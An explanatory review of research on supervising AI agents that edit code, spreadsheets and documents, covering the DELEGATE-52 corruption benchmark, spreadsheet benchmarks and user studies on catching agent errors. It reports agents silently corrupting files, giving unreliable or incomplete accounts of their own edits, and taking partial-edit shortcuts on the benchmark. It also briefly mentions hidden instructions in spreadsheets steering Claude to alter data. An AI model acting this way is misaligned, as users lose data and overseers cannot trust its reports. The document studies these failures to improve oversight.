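Some developers also ask the agent to check its own work. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that people asked the agent to review code and inspect the running program for them. They also set explicit limits on what it could do. These checks can catch real errors, but they offer less protection if the agent's reports are unreliable, and a person who receives a confident report may see no need to look for themselves.

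### Has anyone tested whether undo makes people careless?

All of this evidence comes from people who either had undo or had nothing at stake. To test the argument, a study would have to give undo to some people but not others and measure how carefully each group watches the agent. The closest studies each do part of this.

*Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) reports three experiments on how the effort an action takes affects planning. When a move in a simple puzzle took several keystrokes instead of one, people planned more and relied less on reacting to the screen. The experiments also studied the effort of recovering from an error, which undo reduces. The results support the first half of the argument by Dix and colleagues, since they suggest that people think less beforehand when actions take little effort. But solving a puzzle is different from supervising someone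 else's work.

In *Now Check Your Input*, a study of data entry, Gould, Cox and colleagues made people pause before they could confirm what they had typed. Short pauses led people to check more, while longer ones led them to switch to another task. A twenty-minute wait for an agent is far longer than those pauses, so many people are probably doing something else when the agent finishes.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for several tasks. In one, the agent sent an email without showing it to them first, and all 20 complained that it hadn't asked. They trusted the agent less in this task, and felt more strongly that it should ask for approval, than in a higher-stakes task where it only had to identify a file and they could check its choice before using it.

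This is consistent with people relaxing when they can still correct a mistake. But the email was visible to another person and could not be taken back, so the students may have been reacting to possible embarrassment. Their responses were also self-reports, and a person who says they want to approve every email may still approve the fiftieth without reading it.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) tests undo features rather than the people who use them. Among other things, it checks whether undo in six tools restores Git projects and small databases, and it replays 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions would have triggered a pause. The only human judgments are one reviewer's ratings of 150 decisions, so it can't show whether undo changes how carefully people supervise agents.

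### An experiment that would settle it

A suitable experiment would ask programmers to supervise an agent on a project they had already spent some time building, with a bonus that depended on the state of the project at the end. That would give them something to lose. Every participant would see the same recorded agent actions, including the same planted mistakes. Some mistakes would be obvious, like a missing folder, and some would be silent, like the renamed `payload` field. The researchers would assign people at random to one of three groups:

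- No undo: participants can repair mistakes only by hand.
- Full undo: a restore button reverses every planted mistake.
- Partial undo: the same button misses shell commands and the database, as it does in many current tools.

The researchers would record how long people spent reading diffs, how many planted mistakes they noticed and how much damage remained at the end. The remaining damage matters most, because undo could make people less careful and still leave them much better off. For example, if people notice 60% of the mistakes without undo but can repair only half of those by hand, they fix 30%. If full undo lowers the share they notice to 54% but lets them repair every mistake they notice, they fix 54%.

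The group with partial undo tests the more worrying version of the argument, because if they supervise as loosely as people with full undo, they may end up with more damage than people with no undo. A fourth group could have partial undo and a short notice listing what it doesn't restore. If the notice led people to check those things, companies could add one at little cost.

Such an experiment would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 54% in the share of planted mistakes that people notice, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,065 observations per group. With ten planted mistakes per person, that would take about 107 people if the observations were independent. But some people are more careful than others, so each person's results will tend to be correlated. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between any two results from the same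 person, each group would need about 200 people. Three groups would need about 600, fewer than Anthropic hired for its test of permission prompts.

A session of two or three hours would still miss habits that take months to form. A company could study those in a trial with its own new users. Withholding undo would expose them to real losses, so it would be fairer to give everyone the same restore feature and vary how prominently the product displays it. Anthropic already tracks approvals and interruptions as its users gain experience. For this trial, it would also need to record how often people open a diff before accepting a change and how often they later repair something they accepted.

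## How do agents make spreadsheets and documents, and how often do they damage them?

An agent can make a spreadsheet or document by writing a program that outputs the file. It can also edit a file the user has open, through an add-in inside Excel or Word. Either way, the file may open normally and still contain wrong numbers or formulas that no longer calculate anything.

Logs of coding sessions leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Counting those requires comparing the finished file with a correct version. In a test that did this with text documents, even the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, on average, after 20 edits.

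### Writing a program that outputs the file

When someone uploads a budget to Claude's general-purpose app and asks for an edit, Claude writes a program to make the change. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* explains that the user then downloads the finished file. The feature is now available on every plan, including the free one. Anthropic's *code execution tool* describes the version for developers, in which Claude can combine shell commands with direct file edits, all in a sandbox. The user's original stays on their computer, so it works as a checkpoint until they replace it with the download.

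An Excel workbook is a compressed folder of smaller files, which hold the cells, formulas, styles, charts and links. A program usually edits a workbook through a library, which is ready-made code for a particular file format. The program loads the workbook, changes it and writes a new file. Anything that the library doesn't support, or that the program didn't load, can be missing from the new file.

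Formulas are easy to lose this way. The Python library openpyxl can load either a cell's formula or the last result that Excel calculated for it. Suppose cell B10 contains `=SUM(B2:B9)` and shows the sum of eight expenses, €4,180. If Claude's program loads the results and saves the workbook, B10 will contain the plain number 4180. The sheet will look the same, and the total will still be correct. But if someone later raises an expense by €300, the total will stay at €4,180 and Excel will show no error.

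Word documents have a similar weakness. A program that replaces a whole paragraph to correct one word can remove the italics and links inside it.

### Editing an open file through an add-in

Claude for Excel runs in a sidebar next to the open workbook. According to Anthropic, its Office add-ins can read and change only files that are already open, and cannot open others. Because Excel saves and recalculates the workbook, the add-in avoids the losses that come from rebuilding the file with a library.

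Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* claims that the add-in preserves formulas, formatting and the links between cells. Claude highlights every cell it updates and warns the user before overwriting existing data. Users can reverse its changes with Excel's undo command. They can also turn on a "Claude Log" tab, where Claude records what it did in each turn.

Even with these protections, Claude can replace a formula with a number if the user clicks through the warning. If a formula takes a figure from another, closed workbook, the add-in cannot open that workbook to check the figure.

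The add-in also accepts workbooks that contain macros, small programs stored in the file, but it does not support the macros. Suppose a macro reads a tax rate from cell E5, and Claude inserts a column to the left of column E. Excel moves the rate to F5 and adjusts the ordinary formulas, but not the address written inside the macro, so the macro will read whatever is now in E5. The user may not notice until the macro next runs, and may never notice if E5 contains a plausible number.

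In its product documentation, Anthropic advises users of its Claude spreadsheet add-in to start with a trusted copy of the workbook before asking for wide-ranging edits, and to review all changes. It doesn't recommend the add-in for audit-critical calculations unless someone verifies them. It also warns that a spreadsheet from an outside source can contain hidden instructions to the model. In Anthropic's tests, such instructions could get Claude to alter critical data when the user let it act without verification.

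### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

To test whether a model edits documents correctly, researchers usually need an expert to prepare the right answer for each task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using edits that can be exactly reversed. In its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, a model changes a document and then, in a new session, changes it back. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in meaning is damage.

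The three researchers work at Microsoft Research. Their benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each of its 310 work environments is built around a real document they found online. These documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 3,700 words. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.) Each environment also has 5 to 10 pairs of edits and some related files that the edits don't require, since people often give a model more material than it needs.

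A round trip starts with the original document *s*. The model follows the forward instruction to produce a changed document *t*, and then follows the backward instruction to turn *t* into a reconstruction, *ŝ*. The next round trip starts from *ŝ*, so earlier damage carries over. After *n* round trips, or 2*n* interactions with the model, the reconstruction score is

RS@2*n* = sim(*s*, *ŝₙ*)

where sim measures how similar the two documents are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each domain, because general measures of similarity missed many changes in meaning. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g costs nothing, but writing 800 g lowers the score considerably.

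One environment uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit organization. The forward instruction tells the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the backward instruction tells it to merge those files into one ledger in date order. Here is how a round trip could go wrong, with invented entries and a simplified score that counts the entries that return intact:

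1. The original ledger has 50 entries.
2. While splitting it, the model copies a train ticket for $143 as $134 and leaves out a $60 order of stickers.
3. In a new session, the model merges the files perfectly. It has only the split files to work from, so it cannot know that one amount is wrong and one entry is missing.
4. The new ledger has 49 entries, of which 48 are correct, so the score is 48/50, or 96%.

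The expense total is now $69 too low. Someone who counted the entries might notice that the stickers are missing, but they would have to check the amounts to find the wrong train fare.

With this method, a model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would score 100%. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 individual edits for such shortcuts. Of all the edits, it classified 93.8% as full or partial attempts at the task, and 16.7% as partial attempts. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

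### How much do models lose?

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each changed document in full. The table shows the average reconstruction scores for six of the models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
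| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

After 20 interactions, the three best models had lost 25% on average, and all 19 models had lost an average of about 50%. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the best models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", but the 25% is the average amount lost, not the chance that an edit goes wrong. The same three models had lost about 5% after a single round trip, so someone who asks for one or two edits should expect much less damage than 25%.

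A short test can also be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after one round trip, but Kimi finished almost 16 points ahead.

Results varied widely by document type. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

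Most of the evidence about supervision comes from programmers, who can run tests and who work on the kind of file that models damage least. Agents are less reliable when they reorganize a contract or a set of lecture notes, and the person supervising them has no equivalent test.

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
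|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With a basic set of tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| The same edit repeated every time | 94.0% | 87.1% |

The two rows on document length come from only five domains, with no unneeded files. The last row also comes from a smaller sample, in which GPT 5.4 scored 66.9% when the edits varied. Longer documents scored lower than shorter ones by about 7 points after one round trip and by more than 30 after ten. Repeating one edit did far less harm than alternating between different ones, probably because different kinds of edit cause different kinds of mistake.

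The damage also continued beyond 20 interactions. When the researchers extended the test to 100, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%. The score fell more slowly in the second half but never stabilized.

### Do tools make the damage worse?

Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse than they had without tools, by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions. Tools should have helped, since a program can move or replace text without retyping the rest, while a model that has to write out a whole document can make a mistake in any line, including lines it was supposed to leave alone.

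The researchers suggest two reasons. First, models working through tools had to process two to five times as much text, and models become less accurate as the amount of text grows. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, says in the company's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* that many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens. Second, the models often rewrote the whole file when they could have used code.

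Willison, who had reviewed Claude's file creation feature, blamed the harness in a Hacker News thread about the research, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He pointed out that reading a whole file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have tools that replace one passage and leave the rest of the file untouched, but this harness had none. He acknowledged that a model could make the same kind of edit with Python, and found that the harness's instructions let the model choose its method. He was confident that an experienced engineer could get better scores by improving the harness, but he didn't try it.

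The results partly support him. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 used code for 45% and 39% of their edits, and each scored about 3 points lower with tools than without. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 used code for only 15% and 10%, and scored 8 to 9 points lower. But GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 are also newer and better models, and with only four models it's impossible to tell whether their losses were smaller because they used more code or because they are better models.

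Tools that replace one passage work best when most of the document should stay the same, such as when correcting a date in a report. They would also help less with DELEGATE-52's tasks than with many everyday edits, because Laban and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that transform the document. Splitting, merging and sorting items into categories were among the hardest. Small corrections by a good coding agent are therefore probably safer than these scores suggest, but reorganizing a long document is still risky unless the agent uses a program to move the text.

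Programs can do unintended damage too. Another person in the same thread described a model that had to update the comment at the top of each file in a project. An ordinary find-and-replace would have been enough, but the model wrote its own tool, which also changed all the line endings in those files.

### What kind of damage is it, and would undo help?

Most round trips did almost no harm, and a few did a great deal. This pattern isn't visible in the average scores, which fall smoothly, as if models lost a little with every edit. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. They attribute about 80% of all the damage to such failures, and their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%.

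| Model | Runs with at least one critical failure | Average loss from critical failures, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 49.7% | 26.6 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 points |

Dividing the second figure by the first shows that runs with a critical failure lost roughly 50 points on average for each model. Gemini had no critical failures in about six runs out of ten and lost about half the score to them in the rest, so its 80.9% doesn't describe a typical document.

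How easy such a large loss is to notice depends on what went wrong. One of the ledger tasks is to convert every amount to euros and then back again. A model that dropped half the entries would leave a visibly shorter file, but one that used the wrong exchange rate on the way back would change every entry and the ledger would still look orderly.

Weaker models do most of their damage by deleting content. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, whose damaged content was mostly still there but wrong.

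Applying these shares to the final scores gives a rough idea of what has improved. GPT 4o lost about 85 points, about 60 to deletion and 25 to corruption. Opus lost about 27 points, about 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption. Opus deleted far less but did not corrupt much less, partly because GPT 4o deleted so much that it had little left to corrupt. The shares come from only 38 of the domains. When the researchers sorted individual failures by type instead, the difference between the models was smaller, with deletion making up 28% of Opus's failures and 43% of GPT 4o's.

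Because the damage is concentrated in a few steps, restoring the version from just before a critical failure would undo most of it. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, since Laban and colleagues didn't test checkpoints or any other form of undo. A checkpoint also only helps if someone finds out which edit did the damage. Suppose the seventh of 20 edits scrambles the amounts in a ledger, and the user notices after the last one. The most recent checkpoint contains the wrong amounts, and restoring the one from before the seventh edit also discards the 13 later edits, most of which may have been fine.

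### Do these results apply to real office work?

DELEGATE-52 simulates its users. Each instruction is complete, the model never asks a question, and nobody looks at the document between edits. Real users sometimes notice a mistake and ask the model to fix it, which would reduce the damage. They also give vaguer instructions and work with longer documents, which would probably increase it.

Every document in the benchmark is plain text, because the scoring programs have to read it. The scores therefore don't measure lost formulas in Excel workbooks or lost links in Word documents. The edits also had to be reversible, so the benchmark leaves out common requests such as shortening a report or improving its style. It compares documents only after both the forward and the backward edit, so it can't show which one caused the damage.

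*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, May 2026) described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how useful AI systems are at work. It said commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and tools made for particular kinds of document. This is plausible, but Microsoft Research gave no measurements of how much the steps and tools help, and Microsoft sells such products.

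Some people in the Hacker News thread argued that a person retyping a whole document would make even more mistakes. Laban and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't settle this. But people rarely edit that way. Someone splitting a ledger normally copies and pastes the entries, which leaves the amounts unchanged.

The scores will also go out of date quickly. The newest model in the test was released in March 2026, and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, while GPT 4o, which is 16 months older, scored 14.7%. More recent models probably do better still. But if corruption continues to fall more slowly than deletion, most of the remaining mistakes will be hard to see.

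### How well do agents build real spreadsheets?

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) had 20 agents build financial spreadsheets and graded both the numbers and the quality of the workbook. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents with weaker models or harnesses passed none. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, fewer than 60% of the numbers were right.

Most of the wrong numbers came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment. In one case, an agent planning salaries that were due every two weeks scheduled the full monthly salary twice a month. A hypothetical employee earning €4,000 a month would then cost €96,000 a year in the plan instead of €48,000. In another case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it.

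Excel can't detect either mistake. It shows an error such as `#REF!` when it can't calculate a formula, but it can calculate the formulas both agents wrote, and the results are wrong because of what the numbers represent.

Even when the numbers were right, the workbooks were often hard to use. Some agents built the timeline for a fixed number of periods, so extending the forecast would mean rebuilding part of the sheet. Others nested formulas so deeply that a person would struggle to check them, which makes later mistakes by people or agents harder to find.

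*MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that Claude's web app produced cleaner formatting than the agents that work inside Excel, which often used inconsistent font colors or left out units. This is surprising, since those agents can use Excel's own formatting commands. It suggests that preserving the formatting of an existing workbook and choosing good formatting for a new one are separate skills.

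Agents in commercial harnesses also did much better than agents using the same underlying model in a simpler harness that the researchers had built. This supports Willison's argument that DELEGATE-52 may understate what good products can do because its harness is basic. But even the top agents did worse on harder tasks. The best score fell from 92.4 out of 100 at the second level of difficulty to 72.6 at the fourth. These scores measure quality, so they aren't comparable with the 16% of tasks passed in the later version.

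*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests models on business workbooks in which several sheets depend on each other, so a wrong number on one sheet can change results on another that the agent never touched. Its results show that current models fall well short of what this work requires.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that agents are worse than people. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998), Raymond Panko reviewed earlier research and concluded that people make mistakes in a few percent of all cells. If the error rate is 2% and mistakes are independent, someone who fills in 200 cells has about a 2% chance of getting them all right. To find out whether a 16% pass rate is better or worse than a professional's, researchers would have to give accountants the same tasks, time limit and grading.

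The two MBABench studies also graded workbooks that agents had built, rather than measuring damage to workbooks that were already correct. DELEGATE-52 measures that kind of damage, but only in text files. A direct test for office users would have an agent make one change to a finished workbook, then compare every cell that should have stayed the same with the original, including its formula and formatting. Unlike DELEGATE-52, this test could use edits that have no inverse, because the researchers would only need to know which cells should not change.

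## How can people check a spreadsheet or document an agent has changed?

The most useful way to check an edited spreadsheet is to compare its formulas with those in the earlier version, then change an input and see whether the results update. For a Word document, the most useful check is to read the marked changes. Office programs have tools for these checks, though some work only in certain editions. But even people who deliberately check an agent's work miss many of its errors, and they often feel confident afterwards.

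### Why is this harder than checking code?

A diff compares two files line by line, which suits program code because code is plain text. Word and Excel files are compressed folders, so Git normally reports only that the file has changed. Unpacking them doesn't help much, because Word may split one sentence across several pieces of markup, and Excel usually stores a cell's text in a different file from the cell itself.

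A reader can miss an important change to prose even when the diff is readable. For example, an agent might reword a contract clause and change "may terminate" to "must terminate". If the diff marks twenty changed words, the reader has to spot that one among them. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revisions, contrasts string-matching diffs, which highlight surface changes, with methods that align passages by meaning.

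In a spreadsheet, the number of changed values is a poor measure of how much the agent did. If 400 formulas use the tax rate in one cell, changing that rate alters 400 results. An agent can also replace a formula without altering any result, and the grid normally shows only results. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that a program's code is separate from the running application, whereas a spreadsheet holds its calculations and results in the same cells.

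Few documents come with tests. If an agent deletes the word "not" from a contract, no test fails. A workbook can have a cell that checks whether two totals agree, but only if someone has added it.

Looking at a document's pages reveals only some of the changes. *WordInferBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 screenshots from 280 pairs of Word documents and a checklist of 81 visual attributes, and the model found about a third of the changes. It usually detected changes to color and bold type but often missed changes to fonts and line spacing. People might do better or worse, but many of the missed changes were barely visible.

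### What do Word, Excel and Google Docs record?

Word's Track Changes marks each insertion and deletion with a name and a time, so a reader can reject one change and keep the rest. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, changes the document directly, and advises care with shared files. In June 2026, Microsoft began the general release of a version of Copilot that can work with tracked changes (Microsoft, 2026). According to Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits*, users can ask Copilot to turn tracking on. Tracking needs to be on before the first edit, because Word doesn't mark changes made earlier.

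When an agent produces a document by running a program, the file often has no tracked changes. Word's Compare command can then compare the original with the new file and show the differences as tracked changes. Google Docs has a similar command, and its suggesting mode works much like Track Changes.

Excel's Show Changes lists edits to values and formulas in workbooks stored on Microsoft's cloud services, including who made each edit, when they made it and what the cell contained before. It doesn't cover formatting or charts. It also can't list individual edits that an agent made to a separate copy, so it is more useful for checking an agent that works through an add-in than one that returns a file for the user to download.

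Microsoft's *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare* describes a program that compares two separate files cell by cell and shows differences in values, formulas and formatting. The program can also compare macros, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook*. But it comes only with Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise, so a self-employed bookkeeper probably doesn't have it.

Version history keeps earlier states of a whole file. Google Docs and Sheets have it, as do Word and Excel for files on OneDrive or SharePoint. Suppose an agent damages section 2 of a shared report on Monday, and a colleague rewrites section 5 on Tuesday. If someone restores the version from before the damage on Wednesday, the colleague's work disappears from the current report. The history normally still includes Tuesday's version, but the colleague has to notice the work is missing to recover it. It is safer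 to open the old version and copy section 2 into the current report.

These records may not identify the agent. An agent working inside a person's copy of Word normally acts through that person's account. In *How to Use the Copilot Legal Agent to Redline Documents in Word*, software trainer Menard demonstrates a Copilot feature for reviewing contracts, and the agent's comments appear under his name. His example covers only comments, and Word may label an agent's tracked insertions differently. If a user uploads an agent's finished file over the old one, the new version will appear under the user's name in version history.

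A colleague may be unable to filter for the agent's edits, but can find them by comparing a copy saved just before the agent starts with another saved as soon as it finishes. If nobody else edits the file in between, any difference between the two copies is the agent's work.

### One missing formula in a budget

The monthly budget from the previous section has eight expenses in cells B2 to B9 and adds them up in B10 with `=SUM(B2:B9)`. Rent, in B2, is €1,200, and travel, in B9, is €0 this month. The total is €4,180. For this example, the budget also has an income of €4,500 in B11 and the money left over, €320, in B12, calculated as `=B11-B10`.

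The user asks an agent to tidy the labels. While doing so, it replaces the formula in B10 with the typed number 4180.

| Check | Correct budget | Agent's version | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the sheet | Total €4,180, left over €320 | Total €4,180, left over €320 | No |
| Compare values | 4180 in B10 | 4180 in B10 | No |
| Compare formulas | `=SUM(B2:B9)` in B10 | 4180 in B10 | Yes |
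| Raise the rent to €1,600 | Total €4,580, left over −€80 | Total €4,180, left over €320 | Yes |

The first two checks miss the error because every number is still correct. After the rent rises, the household appears to have €320 to spare, but it has overspent by €80.

Without the original file, the user can still have Excel show formulas instead of results. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) recommends this view for finding typed numbers where formulas should be, but notes that checking whether a model is accurate is harder. In this budget, the typed total would stand out next to the formula in B12, but it might be missed in a workbook with thousands of formulas.

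Changing an input doesn't require the original either, but it tests only the cells that depend on that input. Suppose the agent had instead shortened the formula to `=SUM(B2:B8)`, which leaves out travel. With travel at €0, the total would still be right, and it would still change correctly when the user raised the rent. The user would have to enter a travel cost to find the fault, whereas comparing the formula with the original would reveal it immediately.

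Comparing formulas can make a harmful change hard to spot among harmless ones. If the agent also inserts a row near the top, Excel will correctly adjust the addresses in many formulas, so the harmful change may be one of dozens listed. Someone with little time could first compare the formulas behind the most important totals, then change one input in each group that feeds them.

### Tools that help people double-check

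These checks only help a person who knows what to look for. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) proposes software to help with that. It describes working with generative AI as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. During the audit, the user may accept the response, find a mistake in it or realize that the request itself was wrong. A co-audit tool is any tool that helps with the audit.

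Examples include two Excel prototypes built at Microsoft Research. One turns generated code back into plain steps that the user can edit. For a request to calculate average monthly sales, it might show that the code divides the sales column by 12. A user whose column already contains monthly figures could see at once that this is wrong.

The second, ColDeco, splits a complicated calculation into helper columns and groups the rows by how the calculation treats them. In one example, a formula builds initials from first, middle and last names. ColDeco separates the rows where the formula produces initials from those where it wrongly returns a missing value, perhaps because some people have no middle name. The user can then check one row from each group instead of reading the whole table.

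Both prototypes explain a calculation that the AI has just written. Neither was designed to detect when an older formula has been removed, so they might not help with the budget. The paper mainly presents design ideas and doesn't measure how many more errors people find with the prototypes.

Gordon and colleagues also warn against relying on a model to check its own work. They cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It said they were, he filed them, and the judge fined him. A different model may do better, but results vary. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a workbook with 12 planted errors. The best found all 12 and the worst found 2. Many missed obvious oddities, such as a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Newer models probably miss fewer, but a user who sees "no errors found" still can't tell from that whether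 the model is good at finding them.

A later paper, *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), adopts the term co-audit and describes another method, generating several answers to the same request and showing the user where they differ. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people analyzing data with AI, some participants tried generated formulas or code on sample data before using them. This resembles changing the rent in the budget and needs no special software.

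### InkSync: warn, verify and audit

For prose, Laban, Vig and colleagues built a text editor called InkSync (*Beyond the Chat*, 2023). They had surveyed 64 professionals about what they did when a chatbot returned a new version of a document, and 17% said they copied the entire new version.

InkSync has the model return a list of separate edits. Each one specifies the words to replace, the replacement, and whether it adds new information. The user accepts or dismisses each edit in place, with three kinds of help:

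- Warn: the editor marks edits that add new information.
- Verify: it suggests web searches for checking that information.
- Audit: afterwards, someone can go through all the text in the document that came from the model.

Thirty-five people tested these features by customizing emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers had altered the model's instructions so that roughly half of its suggestions were false. Participants kept 43.5% of the false suggestions out of their emails when they had the warnings and searches, compared with 23.4% when they didn't. Each check took 44 seconds on average.

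The paper's introduction overstates the effect as a 44% reduction in the false edits people accepted. The average number accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, about a quarter. Participants also seem to have first done the task without help, so practice and growing suspicion may explain part of the improvement.

In a third task, participants audited emails from the first two tasks. When emails went through both verification and the audit, people rejected or flagged 73% of the false edits, more than three times the share when emails went through neither. A second look was clearly worthwhile, but more than a quarter of the false edits still got through.

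InkSync warns the user only if the model flags an edit as adding information. If the model miscopied a $143 train fare as $134, it might not flag the edit, and the user would get no warning. The edit would still be visible in the text, as with Track Changes.

People may not read an edit even when a tool shows it to them. *TreeWriter* (2026) tested a writing tool that highlights the AI's changes and asks for confirmation before applying them. One participant said the highlights saved time when comparing versions, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

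### Do people find the errors in an agent's work?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, answered questions by browsing the web, and participants could review a log of its steps and screenshots.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

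The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text that cited its evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each summary on different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

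In the third study, each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They had the ordinary log for all eight, and for four of them they also had the list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant evidence.

| | Ordinary log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
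| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row, calculated from the published averages, shows that the new display didn't help people find any more errors. The small gain in correct judgments came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary log. The apparent time savings could be due to chance in a study this small. The rise in confidence is somewhat better supported, but its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero.

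The researchers suggest that check marks beside the requirements may have added to this false confidence. They had prepared the list by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list repeated the error. An agent's summary of its spreadsheet edits has the same weakness. If the summary mentions only the tidied labels, it gives the user no reason to look at B10.

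In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes closer to silent corruption. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result (39%). Those who recognized the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the work was still wrong, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

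Most participants did check, but many of their checks couldn't have found the problem:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came when they ran only a general check, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. The supplied example couldn't reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund could, because the balance should then be zero. Entering a travel cost in the budget works the same way, since the user knows what the answer should be.

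Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of office work, an accountant who seldom uses AI may be better at checking a budget than an AI enthusiast who doesn't know accounting.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may also have helped. A single visible failure seemed to have only a brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

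These tasks were short, which probably made them easier to review than much real work. The 17 developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which the researchers say made the work easier to review afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, so people need to assess its actions while it works.

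Sabouri and colleagues tried this in Excel with an agent called PISTA, which pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the step, highlights the cells and shows the formula, so the user could see the typed number in B10 as soon as it appeared. The user can correct that step, and PISTA redoes the later steps that depend on it.

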